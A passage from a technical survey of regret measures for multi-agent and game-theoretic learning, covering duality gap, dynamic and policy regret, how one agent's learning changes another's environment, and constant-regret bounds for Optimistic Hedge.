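= Σₜ [ max over μ′ of V(μ′, νᵗ) − min over ν′ of V(μᵗ, ν′) ].

The term in the last line is the duality gap of episode t. It is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the summed gap to judge play in a matrix game whose payoffs may change every round. Over the 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, the summed gap is about 11,500.

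They also define dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret, called dynamic Nash-value regret here:

| Σₜ V(μᵗ, νᵗ) − Σₜ V*ₜ |,

where V*ₜ is the value of the game played in round t, meaning player 1's payoff at equilibrium. This is never larger than the summed duality gap, because V(μᵗ, νᵗ) and V*ₜ both lie between the minimum and the maximum that define the gap. It can be far smaller. In matching pennies V* is 0, and player 1 wins about 37 over the whole run, so the dynamic Nash-value regret is 37. Player 1's winnings on one part of each circuit cancel its losses on another. A low score therefore means that the players' total payoff was close to the total value of the games, even if no single round was close to equilibrium.

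The absolute value matters when one learning system controls both players, because without it one player's regret can fall only if the other's rises. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses this signed version, in which player 2's regret is the negative of player 1's. In the example, player 1's signed regret is −37 and player 2's is 37. The signed version does show whether one player did better than the equilibrium value.

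Zhang and colleagues introduced their measure to replace one that Cardoso and colleagues proposed in 2019, which compares total payoffs with the value of the summed payoff matrix. They show the problem with the older measure using a game of T rounds. In the first half, the game is matching pennies, which has value 0. In the second half, the player who receives the payoff can always secure 1 by choosing the first column, so each round has value 1. But the summed matrix has value 0, so two players who play the exact equilibrium of every round have a regret of T/2 under the older measure and zero under the new one.

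### Why √T is not always reachable

An earlier preprint by Roy, Chen and colleagues (2019), *Online and Bandit Algorithms for Nonstationary Stochastic Saddle-Point Optimization*, studied a similar measure for functions fₜ(x, y) that one player minimises and the other maximises. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its theorems claims that regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, is always achievable. They reject this with a counterexample in which every payoff matrix has identical columns.

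If the columns are identical, the row player's loss depends only on the row it chooses, and the value of the round is the smallest loss among the rows. Dynamic Nash-value regret is then the row player's ordinary dynamic regret, which grows linearly if a coin toss after each choice decides which of two rows has the smaller loss, as in the earlier example with a single learner.

Roy and colleagues assume that the functions curve upwards in x and downwards in y, which is not quite the setting of payoff matrices, and they describe the disputed theorem as a bound on a weaker form of dynamic regret. Even with this curvature, a sublinear bound needs some limit on how much the game changes, as with a single learner. An example is fₜ(x, y) = (x − cₜ)² − y², with x between −1 and 1, y between −1/2 and 1/2, and cₜ set to 1 or −1 by a fair coin. Every round has value 0, but the expected loss is x² +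 1 − y², which is at least 3/4.

### When equilibrium values are not unique

Comparing payoffs with the value of a game makes sense in zero-sum games because all their equilibria have the same value. Suppose (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′) are equilibria. Then V(μ, ν) ≥ V(μ′, ν) because μ is a best response to ν, and V(μ′, ν) ≥ V(μ′, ν′) because ν′ is a minimising response to μ′. Swapping the two pairs gives the reverse inequality, so the values are equal.

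Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that other games have no such property. In the corridor game, robot 1 earns 2 in the equilibrium where it always goes and robot 2 always waits, 1.4 when they take turns, and 0.8 in the equilibrium where the roles are reversed. If the robots take turns for 10,000 episodes, robot 1's regret is 6,000 against the first value, zero against the second and −6,000 against the third. The robots cannot both use the value of their own favourite equilibrium as the benchmark, because matching both would require a total of 4 per episode and the corridor yields at most 2.8.

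Jiang and colleagues therefore drop the equilibrium's value and measure only the incentive to deviate. Their dynamic equilibrium regret is

Σₜ maxᵢ [ max over π′ of Vᵢ(π′, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ],

with values taken in the game of episode t, which may itself change. If the agents choose independently, each term measures the distance from a Nash equilibrium. If a shared random signal coordinates them, the same formula measures the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium. For correlated equilibrium, the deviating agent may also see each recommended action before replacing it.

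The total is at least as large as any single agent's dynamic regret and at most the sum of all of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the total is therefore between half the summed duality gap and the full summed gap. For the Hedge players, the total is about 9,400 and the summed gap is 11,500. The share of episodes in which some agent could gain more than ε by deviating is at most the total divided by εT, so if the total is sublinear in T, the agents are close to equilibrium in almost all episodes.

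The measure doesn't distinguish between equilibria. The robots score zero whether they take turns and earn 1.4 each or play the symmetric equilibrium and earn 0.8 each. The measure describes the joint policy, so it suits cases where all agents follow the same system. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a navigation app whose drivers all follow its routes and find that none of them could do better by switching. Jiang and colleagues leave open how to guarantee low regret for each agent whatever the others do.

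### One learner against an opponent it does not control

Some work studies a single learner whose opponent may do anything. Nash-value regret, Σₜ [V* − V(πᵗ)], compares the learner's payoff with V*, the highest value it can guarantee against any opponent. With more than two agents, one can treat all the others as a single opponent. This benchmark is unique even in general-sum games, but it can be very low. In the corridor, V* is 0.8, which a robot gets by always waiting. If both robots always wait, both have zero Nash-value regret, although either would gain 1.2 per episode by switching to go–go.

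*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises the benchmark when the opponent is less harmful to the learner than it could be. Its empirical Nash-value regret replaces V* with the value of a restricted game, in which the opponent may use in each state only the action probabilities that it used there in at least one of the T episodes. One computes this value backwards from the last step.

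If robot 2 only ever used q = 0.2, the restricted game is worth 1.44 to robot 1, the value of its best response. If robot 2 used both q = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the benchmark is 0.90, the value of waiting at step 1 and going at step 2. If it used q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, the benchmark is 0.80, the same as V*. The measure equals static regret when the opponent is fixed, and it becomes less demanding as the opponent's policies become more varied.

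For any one sequence of play, dynamic regret is at least as large as static regret, which is at least as large as empirical Nash-value regret, which is at least as large as Nash-value regret. The middle inequality holds because the policy that secures the restricted value earns at least that much against each policy the opponent used. For the robot that plays go–wait against q = 0.2 and then q = 0.8, the four totals are 4,200, 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000, in that order.

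Researchers use the weaker measures because a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions may need exponentially many episodes to achieve low static regret. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved a worst-case regret bound of order √T against the empirical benchmark in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*.

### Counting how the others would have reacted

All the benchmarks so far hold the other agents' policies fixed as they were played. In the matching-pennies run, player 1's best fixed action is heads, which would have earned about 68 against player 2's recorded play. Player 1 earned 37, so its static regret is 31. But if player 1 had shown heads every time, player 2's Hedge rule would have moved to tails within a few hundred rounds, and player 1 would have lost about 9,800.

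Policy regret puts the reaction into the benchmark. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe the opponent by response functions fₜ, which map the learner's policies up to episode t to the opponent's policy in that episode. With V the learner's value,

PR(T) = max over π of Σₜ [ V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πᵗ, fₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ)) ].

The first term is what the learner would have earned if it had played π from the start and the opponent had reacted. In matching pennies, player 1's best constant policy on this measure is to show heads with probability 0.5035. This exploits player 2's initial preference for heads without making player 2 adapt much, and earns about 22. Player 1's policy regret is therefore −15, and player 2's, calculated the same way, is 59.

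The other robot's reaction can also raise the benchmark. The two robots that always respond to each other's previous policy earn 0.4 per episode on average and have a static regret of 6,000 over 10,000 episodes. If robot 1 had committed to go–go, robot 2 would have waited from the second episode on, and robot 1 would have earned 2 in each of those episodes. Its policy regret is therefore about 16,000.

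The benchmark depends on the opponent. If the opponent always picks the policy that hurts the learner most, the benchmark is the Nash value of the zero-sum game. If the opponent maximises its own reward, the benchmark is the value of a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits first and the other responds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents that remember only the learner's last m policies. Once the learner has played the same policy for m episodes, the opponent's response stops changing, and the paper uses that response to define the benchmark.

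*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the comparison strategy depend on the history of play and change over time. Its example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players keep their static regret sublinear, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat nevertheless has linear static regret, because static regret holds the opponent's recorded moves fixed, and defecting against constant cooperation would have earned more every time. The paper's new measure, repeated policy regret, accounts for the retaliation that defecting would have provoked, and under it tit-for-tat's regret is sublinear.

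No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent can penalize the learner forever for its first policy.

### Adaptive Markov coarse regret

Policy regret is defined only if one knows how the other agents would have reacted to a different policy. When they learn by unknown rules, the record of play does not determine those reactions, because a different policy would have led to different states and data, and every agent would have learned something different. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by considering changes to one action at a time.

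They study games without a fixed end, in which future rewards count for less by a constant discount factor. Let Aᵢ(πᵗ; s, a′) be agent i's expected gain from choosing action a′ on the current visit to state s, if the others play πᵗ now and everyone, including agent i, follows πᵗ from the next state on. Adaptive Markov coarse regret is

(1/T) Σₛ Σᵢ max{ 0, max over a′ of Σₜ Aᵢ(πᵗ; s, a′) },

where T counts steps and the inner sum runs over the visits to s. For each agent and state, it finds the single action that would have gained most over all visits. The action's effect on future states counts, but nobody has to guess how the others would have learned from it. The formula is already an average, so the goal is for it to tend to zero.

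With only one state, the measure is the sum of the agents' static regrets divided by T. For the Hedge players it is (31 + 110)/10,000, or about 0.014, so circling an equilibrium forever counts as success. If the policies converge, every state keeps a constant share of the visits, and the measure tends to zero, then the limit is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating in any state.

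The main attraction of this measure is that ordinary learning methods can keep it low. D'Andrea and Light prove that it differs from the agents' time-averaged static regret in each state, computed from their estimated action values, by at most 2N times the average error in those estimates. Regret against a fixed Markov policy is harder to keep low. D'Andrea and Light know of no proof that independent learners with partial feedback can keep it sublinear in a general game without episodes, and no proof that they cannot.

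The measure weights each state by how often the agents visit it. If the share of visits to a state tends to zero, mistakes there stop counting, however large they are.

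## How one agent's learning becomes another agent's changing environment

In a Markov game with fixed rules, the environment that agent i faces changes only because the other agents change their policies. A limit on how fast they learn therefore also limits agent i's variation budget, and the single-agent bounds on dynamic regret then apply.

### The sum-of-changes inequality

For the induced decision process of agent i, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, write the average reward for action a in state s as

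Σ over a₋ᵢ of [ Πⱼ≠ᵢ πⱼ(aⱼ | s) ] · rᵢ(s, a, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The transition probabilities have the same form.

The shift of agent j between two episodes is the largest amount of probability it moves from some actions to others in any one state and step. In each state and step, the amount moved is half the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's action probabilities. When robot 2 in the corridor goes from q = 0.2 to q = 0.8, its shift is 0.6.

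Suppose agent 1 has three fellow agents, and all three change their policies overnight. Make the changes one at a time. When only agent 2 switches to its new policy, agent 1's average reward for any action changes by at most agent 2's shift, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policies of agents 3 and 4 merely average the effect. The same holds when agent 3 switches and then agent 4. Adding the three steps gives

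change in agent i's induced process ≤ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (shift of agent j),

both for the average reward of any action and for the probability that moves between next states. If no agent shifts by more than η per episode, the change is at most (N − 1)η. Robot 2's shift of 0.6 lowers robot 1's average reward for going by exactly 0.6 and raises the risk of a jam by exactly 0.6, so the inequality cannot be improved in general.

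Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, use the same one-at-a-time replacement for teams with a shared reward. They split the change in an agent's transitions into one part for each team member, including the agent itself. Their guarantee that an update improves the team's return requires the sum of all the agents' policy changes to stay within a limit δ, which they enforce by allowing each of the N agents a change of only δ/N. In their experiments on StarCraft combat tasks, where every agent had the same limit on its own update, the summed change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Learning soon stalled when the limits were loose, especially on maps with many agents, while very tight limits made the updates too small to improve the policies much.

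### When the sum overstates the change

The bound (N − 1)η is a worst case. With eleven robots at the corridor, robot 1 gets through only if the other ten all wait. If each of the ten raises its probability of going from 0 to 0.01, the chance of a free corridor falls from 1 to 0.904, a change of 0.096, almost the full 10 × 0.01. But if each raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.51, the chance falls only from 0.00098 to 0.00080, since robot 1 was nearly always blocked anyway. If robot 1's reward depends on the fraction of the others that go, the change is at most 0.01 however many robots there are.

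The learning rule also affects how much the other agents change agent i's process. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measures the others' change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two probability distributions can be told apart. For agents that choose independently, the divergence of the joint policy is the sum of the individual divergences, and the shift is at most the square root of half the divergence. With learning rate ε and payoffs between 0 and 1, one Hedge update has a divergence of at most ε²/8. A single Hedge learner therefore shifts by at most ε/4 per round, and N − 1 of them together change agent i's process by at most √(N − 1) · ε/4. With 100 others, the factor is 10 instead of 100. The rest of this section uses the general factor N − 1, which covers any learning rule.

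Li and colleagues also give a dynamic-regret bound of order δ^(1/4)T, where δ is the largest divergence between the other agents' consecutive joint policies. The bound is linear in T unless δ shrinks as T grows. It also looks too small. A divergence of δ permits a shift of order √δ per episode, so the variation budget V is of order √δ·T. The best rate for noisy feedback, T^(2/3)V^(1/3), is then δ^(1/6)T, which is larger than their bound.

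### One restarting learner among slow ones

The following calculation uses only the inequality and the restart argument for a single learner, but it is not taken from a published theorem. Agent i has k actions in a repeated game with payoffs between 0 and 1. After each round, it sees what each of its actions would have earned against the actions the others actually drew. The other agents shift by at most η per round, and agent i runs Hedge and restarts it every B rounds.

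Compare agent i, within each block, with the action that was best in the block's first round.

- Learning: Hedge loses at most c√B per block against that action, where c = 2√(ln k). Over T/B blocks the total is cT/√B.
- Staleness: after s rounds, every action's average payoff has changed by at most s(N − 1)η, so the action is at most 2s(N − 1)η worse than the current best. The average of s over a block is just under B/2, so the total over T rounds is at most (N − 1)ηTB.

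The dynamic regret of agent i is therefore at most cT/√B + (N − 1)ηTB. The best length is B = (c / (2(N − 1)η))^(2/3), and the regret is then of order

T · ((N − 1)η)^(1/3).

If the other agents are ordinary Hedge learners tuned for T rounds, their shifts are below 1/√T. Setting η = 1/√T gives agent i a regret bound of (N − 1)^(1/3) T^(5/6). A lone learner in a fixed game has regret of order √T, so the other learners raise the power of T and add a factor that grows with N.

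For k = 2, the bound is 2.66(N − 1)^(1/3)T^(5/6). The table shows this bound per round beside the bound on static regret, which does not depend on N. The largest possible loss per round is 1.

| T | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | Static regret, any N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.23 (no information) | 0.0017 |
| 10⁹ | 0.084 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.00005 |
| 10¹² | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.12 | 0.000002 |

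The average loss depends on (N − 1)²/T, so with ten times as many other agents, agent i needs 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. If the others all use Hedge, the refinement above replaces N − 1 with √(N − 1), and ten times as many rounds are enough.

The exponent 5/6 comes from noise in what agent i observes. If the agent saw the exact average payoff of every action, it could play the best reply to the previous round's policies and lose at most 2(N − 1)ηT in total after the first round, which is 2(N − 1)√T here.

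The same substitution works in a game with states and bandit feedback. From one episode to the next, average rewards at each of the H steps change by at most (N − 1)η, and the next-state probabilities change by at most 2(N − 1)η in total, so the variation budget Δ is at most 3H(N − 1)ηT. The bound for RestartQ-UCB, the restarting form of Q-learning, becomes (3SA(N − 1)η)^(1/3)H²T, up to logarithmic factors. With η = 1/√T this is again of order (N − 1)^(1/3)T^(5/6), but the other factors are large. For two agents, S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, the bound does not fall below the trivial loss of 10 per episode until T is about 14 billion, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

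Mao and colleagues make a similar substitution for a team of two agents with a shared reward. Agent 1 runs RestartQ-UCB without seeing agent 2's actions or rewards. Mao and colleagues measure agent 2's learning by its switching cost, the number of times it changes its action in some state at some step. If the switching cost is of order T^β, agent 1's dynamic regret is of order T^((β+2)/3), which is T^(5/6) for β = 1/2. Some learning algorithms satisfy this condition because they are designed to switch rarely. Hedge doesn't satisfy it, because it changes its probabilities slightly in every round and its switching cost is therefore proportional to T. But these changes are small enough that the sum-of-changes inequality still gives a useful bound.

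### When every agent restarts

The calculation for agent i works because agent i learns faster than the other agents. For T = 10⁶ and two agents with two actions each, its best block length is 88 rounds and its learning rate is 0.089. Its policy can shift by up to 0.022 per round, 22 times as much as the other agent's. The other agent therefore faces a quickly changing game, and the calculation gives it no regret guarantee.

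Suppose instead that all agents restart every B rounds and tune Hedge to that length. Each then has a learning rate of √(ln k / B) and may shift by a quarter of that per round. Now η is of order 1/√B, so the staleness term (N − 1)ηTB is of order (N − 1)T√B, which is no smaller than T for any B. With the constants included, the bound per round is

2√(ln k)/√B + (N − 1)√(ln k)·√B/4.

The product of the two terms is (N − 1)(ln k)/2 for any B, so their sum is at least √(2(N − 1) ln k). For two agents with two actions this is 1.18, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1. A more careful comparison inside each block would lower the constant, but the bound would still be proportional to T. Restarting the agents at different times makes things worse, because each restart can abruptly change one agent's policy in the middle of another agent's block.

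Regret may still be small when the bound is useless, because the argument behind the bound treats the other agents' changes as if an adversary had chosen them and ignores how they learn. In the matching-pennies example, two ordinary Hedge players did have linear dynamic regret, but certain optimistic rules keep it to order √T in the same game. A proof of a sublinear bound for agents that all learn at the same speed must use the fact that they follow known rules.

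### A partner that adapts slowly

Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, analyzed a game with states in which a controlled learner (agent 1) works with a partner that adapts slowly (agent 2). Their example is an autopilot that shares a car with a driver who is still getting used to it. The agents receive the same reward, between 0 and 1 per step, and agent 1 knows the rules of the game. Each agent commits to a policy for the episode without seeing the other's choice, then sees the other's policy when the episode ends. Agent 2 can adapt in any way, as long as it does so slowly.

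The policy change magnitude ρ₂ is the largest total absolute change in agent 2's action probabilities in any state between consecutive episodes, which is twice the shift defined above. The influence I₂ is the largest possible ratio of the change in state-to-state transition probabilities to the change in agent 2's policy that caused it, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the corridor, I₂ is 1 because if robot 1 always goes, robot 2 alone determines whether the corridor jams. If I₂ = 0, agent 2 affects only the rewards.

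They measure static regret, with each policy scored by its long-run average reward per step. Even this weaker measure is hard to keep low when I₂ is positive. The gap between a fixed comparison policy and agent 1's policy is a sum over states of the gain from better actions in each state, weighted by how often the comparison policy would visit it. If the weights were constant, agent 1 could run a separate no-regret learner in each state and add up the results. But the weights depend on agent 2's policy, and between consecutive episodes they change by up to I₂ρ₂/(1 − e^(−1/ω)), where ω is the mixing time, a measure of how many steps it takes for the starting state's influence to fade.

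The algorithm therefore uses only recent data. In each state, agent 1 runs an optimistic learner on the long-run values of its actions, counting the latest values twice as a forecast for the next episode. One version restarts every B episodes, but Radanovic and colleagues worry that a human partner may react badly to the abrupt policy changes this causes. Their main algorithm, ExpDRBias, instead averages the policies of learners that use the last 1, 2, ..., B episodes.

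With a learning rate of B^(−1/4), and if neither agent's policy changes by more than k times this rate per episode, their Theorem 1 bounds the regret by

2(R + k²C²) · T·B^(−3/4) + [ 6I₂ρ₂ / (1 − e^(−1/ω))² ] · T·B,

where R is a constant of the learner and C grows with the mixing time. The first term is the cost of learning from short windows. It falls faster than the T/√B of ordinary Hedge because the partner's slow change makes the forecasts accurate. The second term is staleness, and it vanishes if agent 2 has no influence on the transitions.

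If ρ₂ is of order T^(−α), the window B = T^(4α/7) gives the two terms the same order, and the regret is of order T^(max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4)). The table lists the values for T = 10⁶, ignoring constants. The comparison in its last column is explained below.

| α | ρ₂ | Window B | Regret | Per episode | Best reply to last policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 7 | T^(25/28) | 0.23 | T^(3/4) |
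| 1/2 | 0.001 | 52 | T^(11/14) | 0.052 | T^(1/2) |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 2,700 | T^(4/7) | 0.0027 | constant |
| 7/4 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | all episodes | T^(1/4) | 0.00003 | constant |

A partner that runs Hedge with a learning rate of order 1/√T corresponds to α = 1/2. At α = 1, the partner's changes over the run sum to at most a constant, but the regret bound is still larger than √T. At α = 0, the partner may keep changing by a constant amount, and achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard under a standard assumption about noisy parity problems. Radanovic and colleagues also show that low regret leads to a good joint return in games that satisfy a smoothness condition.

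The bound has a large constant factor, which grows with up to the sixth power of the mixing time ω, compared with the second power in earlier results for fixed transitions. If ω = 10, the sixth power is a million. With α = 1/2, the average regret falls as T^(−3/14), so offsetting a factor of a million takes 10²⁸ times as many episodes.

A much simpler rule has a better bound in this setting. Agent 1 knows the rules and sees agent 2's last policy, so it can compute the best reply to that policy and play it in the next episode. By the lemmas of Radanovic and colleagues, one episode's change in agent 2's policy alters the average reward of any policy by at most ρ₂(1 + I₂/(1 − e^(−1/ω))). Last episode's best reply is therefore at most twice that amount below the current best, and the regret is at most

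1 + 2ρ₂T(1 + I₂/(1 − e^(−1/ω))).

This bounds dynamic regret, and therefore static regret too. The bound is of order ωT^(1−α), so it grows only linearly with the mixing time. For α = 1/2, ω = 10, I₂ = 1 and T = 10⁶, it is 0.023 per episode. The staleness term of Theorem 1 alone is about 34, which is uninformative because no agent can lose more than 1.

ExpDRBias has two possible advantages over this rule. First, when I₂ = 0, α is at least 1/4 and the window covers all episodes, the first term of Theorem 1 alone gives static regret of order T^(1/4), which beats T^(1−α) for α below 3/4. Second, its policy changes gradually, which matters if the partner's speed depends on what agent 1 does. For the two corridor robots that always play the best reply to each other's last policy, ρ₂ is as large as it can be. But even for ω = 1, the guaranteed limit on ExpDRBias's change, 9B^(−1/4)/(1 − e^(−1/ω))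 + 2/B, is below the trivial limit of 2 only when the window exceeds about 2,600 episodes. At α = 1/2, that requires a run of nearly a trillion episodes.

DiGiovanni and Tewari, in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, point out that the bound of Radanovic and colleagues uses the weaker, static benchmark and requires agent 1 to observe its partner's whole policy. Their own learner sees only the opponent's actions, but it knows the rules of the game. It assumes that the opponent switches between a few fixed policies from a known family, estimates the current one from the observed actions, and discards its estimate when the frequencies of those actions change noticeably. Its regret is of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of fixed policies in the sequence and the benchmark is computed with knowledge of every policy and switching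 time. The result requires each policy to last long enough for the learner to notice the switch and relearn, so it does not cover a partner that drifts a little in every episode, like a Hedge learner.

Results for several simultaneous learners also differ in whether they require I₂ = 0. According to Yorulmaz and colleagues, the earlier sublinear guarantee of Erez and colleagues covers agents that affect one another's losses but not one another's transitions. Their own result removes this restriction, but its rate becomes much slower as the number of steps H grows.

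### Many agents in a linear system

In some games the other learners increase the factor in front of a regret bound and leave the power of T unchanged. Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, extend a method for controlling a system with one agent to N agents. The state is a vector x, for example the temperatures of several rooms, and each agent i applies a control uᵢ:

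xₜ₊₁ = F xₜ + E₁u₁,ₜ + … + E_N u_N,ₜ + wₜ.

The matrices F and Eᵢ are fixed, and the disturbance wₜ may be any sequence of bounded vectors. Each agent has its own convex cost, which may change arbitrarily over time.

In the single-agent method, the agent starts from a given feedback rule that keeps the undisturbed system stable. It adds a correction, a weighted combination of the most recent disturbances, and learns the weights by online gradient descent. It computes each disturbance, which it never observes directly, by subtracting the predicted next state from the actual one. The state depends linearly on the weights, so the problem is convex.

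With N agents, the simplest extension treats the other agents' actions as part of the disturbance. Agent i computes this combined disturbance as xₜ₊₁ − Fxₜ − Eᵢuᵢ,ₜ and applies the single-agent theorem. The combined disturbance can be N times as large as the real one, and the costs may grow with the square of the state, so the regret bound is of order N²√T. If agent i also observes the combined effect of the others' controls, it can subtract that to recover the real disturbance, and the bound falls to order N√T. If a change in the state changes the costs by at most a proportional amount, however large the state is, the polynomial dependence on N disappears.

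| What agent i observes | Main further condition | Static regret | Rounds needed if N is 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | Others' controls stay bounded | N²√T | 10,000 times as many |
| State and others' combined input | Joint stability; others use the same type of policy | N√T | 100 times as many |
| The same | As above, and costs grow at most linearly | √T, up to logarithms | About the same |

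The last column gives the number of rounds needed to keep the average regret constant, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Requiring joint stability is a real restriction, because rules that each stabilise a system alone can destabilise it together. Suppose two agents control a single number with xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + u₁ + u₂. Either agent alone can stabilise the system by playing u = −1.5x, which returns x to zero in one step. If both do so, the next state is −1.5x, so a state of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in magnitude without limit. The N²√T bound therefore assumes that the other agents' controls stay bounded, which individually stabilising rules do not guarantee.

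The power of T stays at 1/2 for two reasons. First, the other agents' controls move the state but do not change the effect of agent i's own control, since F and Eᵢ are fixed. In the corridor, by contrast, robot 2's policy determines whether robot 1 causes a jam by going. Second, the regret is static. Barakat and colleagues call it policy regret because changing one agent's controls changes the later states, but the comparison keeps the other agents' controls as they were played. Against a benchmark that changes over time, the bound would need another term for how much the benchmark changes.

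Barakat and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √T. Their proof uses a system in which the controls have no effect on the state, so it also applies to a single agent. It does not establish how regret depends on N, and whether the factors N² and N are necessary remains open.

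## What happens when every agent uses the same learning rule

In self-play, all agents follow the same known learning rule, so a proof can use that rule to bound how fast each agent's environment changes. In repeated games, self-play lowers each player's static regret from order √T to a constant. The improvement is smaller in Markov games, where dynamic regret stays sublinear only under further conditions.

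### The last payoff as a forecast

If everyone in a fixed repeated game learns slowly, the last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. Optimistic Hedge uses this forecast by counting the last round twice. Let Uᵗ(a) be the total that action a would have earned in rounds 1 to t, and uᵗ(a) what it would have earned in round t. The player then chooses a in round t + 1 with probability proportional to

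exp( η [ Uᵗ(a) + uᵗ(a) ] ).

The results below assume exact full-information feedback on each player's d actions. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, trace the analysis of this rule to an inequality that Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire proved in 2015. With one valid choice of constants, it bounds the static regret of player i by

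Regᵢ(T) ≤ (ln d)/η + η Σₜ (δᵢᵗ)² − (1/2η) Σₜ (mᵢᵗ)².

Here δᵢᵗ is the largest change in any of the player's payoffs since the previous round, and mᵢᵗ is the player's shift, the amount of probability it moves between actions. The first term accounts for regret from starting without knowledge, and the second for regret from wrong forecasts. The third term lowers the bound when the player shifts probability, and the usual √T analysis of Hedge drops it.

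One player's movement is another player's forecast error. By the sum-of-changes inequality, δᵢᵗ is at most the sum of the other players' shifts, and the square of a sum of N − 1 numbers is at most N − 1 times the sum of their squares. Adding the bounds for all N players counts each player's squared shift N − 1 times, so

Σᵢ Regᵢ(T) ≤ N(ln d)/η + Nη + [ (N − 1)²η − 1/(2η) ] Σₜ Σⱼ (mⱼᵗ)².

The term Nη covers the first round, when there is no forecast. If η is at most 1/(√2(N − 1)), the bracket is zero or negative, so the last term can be dropped and the bound no longer depends on T. With a larger step size, every movement adds to the bound, and the players may keep moving for all T rounds. This argument therefore requires a step size that shrinks like 1/N.

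| Players, with two actions each | Largest step size | Bound on the sum of static regrets | Average per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 89 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.0071 | 9,700 | 97 |

The regret bound for ordinary Hedge is 1,665 per player after a million rounds. Measuring how far strategies move by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the refinement for Hedge learners, replaces (N − 1)² with a multiple of N − 1 and allows a step size of order 1/√N.

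*Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) shows that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game run Optimistic Hedge with a step size of 1/2, their regrets add up to at most 2 ln(d₁d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are their numbers of actions, and that some game comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

A bound on the sum of regrets does not bound each player's regret, because one player's negative regret could offset another's large regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of static regrets cannot be negative. With half the largest step size, the bracketed coefficient of the squared movement is strictly negative, so the players' total squared movement must stay bounded. If each player has two actions, this total is at most 4.4, however long they play. Substituting this bound into the inequality for one player gives a constant bound on that player's regret.

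This step fails in general-sum games, where the sum of regrets can be far below zero. Syrgkanis and colleagues instead used the cruder fact that each player moves by at most order η per round. Forecasts are therefore wrong by at most order Nη, and the regret is at most of order (ln d)/η + N²η³T. The best step size gives a bound of order √N · T^(1/4), up to the dependence on d.

### Constant regret in repeated games

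Removing T from the bound for general-sum games took eleven more years. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich reached a power of log T in 2021. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (*Constant Individual Regret in General Games*) and Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (*Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*) independently proved bounds that do not depend on T in August and September 2026. Under their rules, agents forecast from many earlier rounds instead of one. Soleymani and Piliouras then proved a bound of order √N · ln d with a different rule, multiplicatively optimistic regret matching.

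The following table uses the bounds collected by Ha and Luo (2026) in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. The last column is for ten players with four actions each and a million rounds, and leaves out all constants.

| Rule or source | Order of each player's static regret | Size without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge against any opponents | √(T ln d) | 1,200 |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2015 | √N · ln d · T^(1/4) | 140 |
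| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021 | N · ln d · (ln T)⁴ | 500,000 |
| Optimistic Hedge, step size tuned to T, 2026 | √N · ln d · ln T | 61 |
| Liu and colleagues | N²¹ · (ln d)⁴ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Abbadi and colleagues | N³ · (ln d)² | 1,900 |
| Soleymani and Piliouras; Ha and Luo | √N · ln d | 4.4 |

A bound that is constant in T can therefore still be useless for ten players.

Plain Optimistic Hedge also has constant regret. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves that for every small enough fixed step size η, each player's regret is at most (ln d)/η + Cη, where C and the largest allowed step size depend only on the numbers of players and actions. The proof shows that C is finite but does not give its value.

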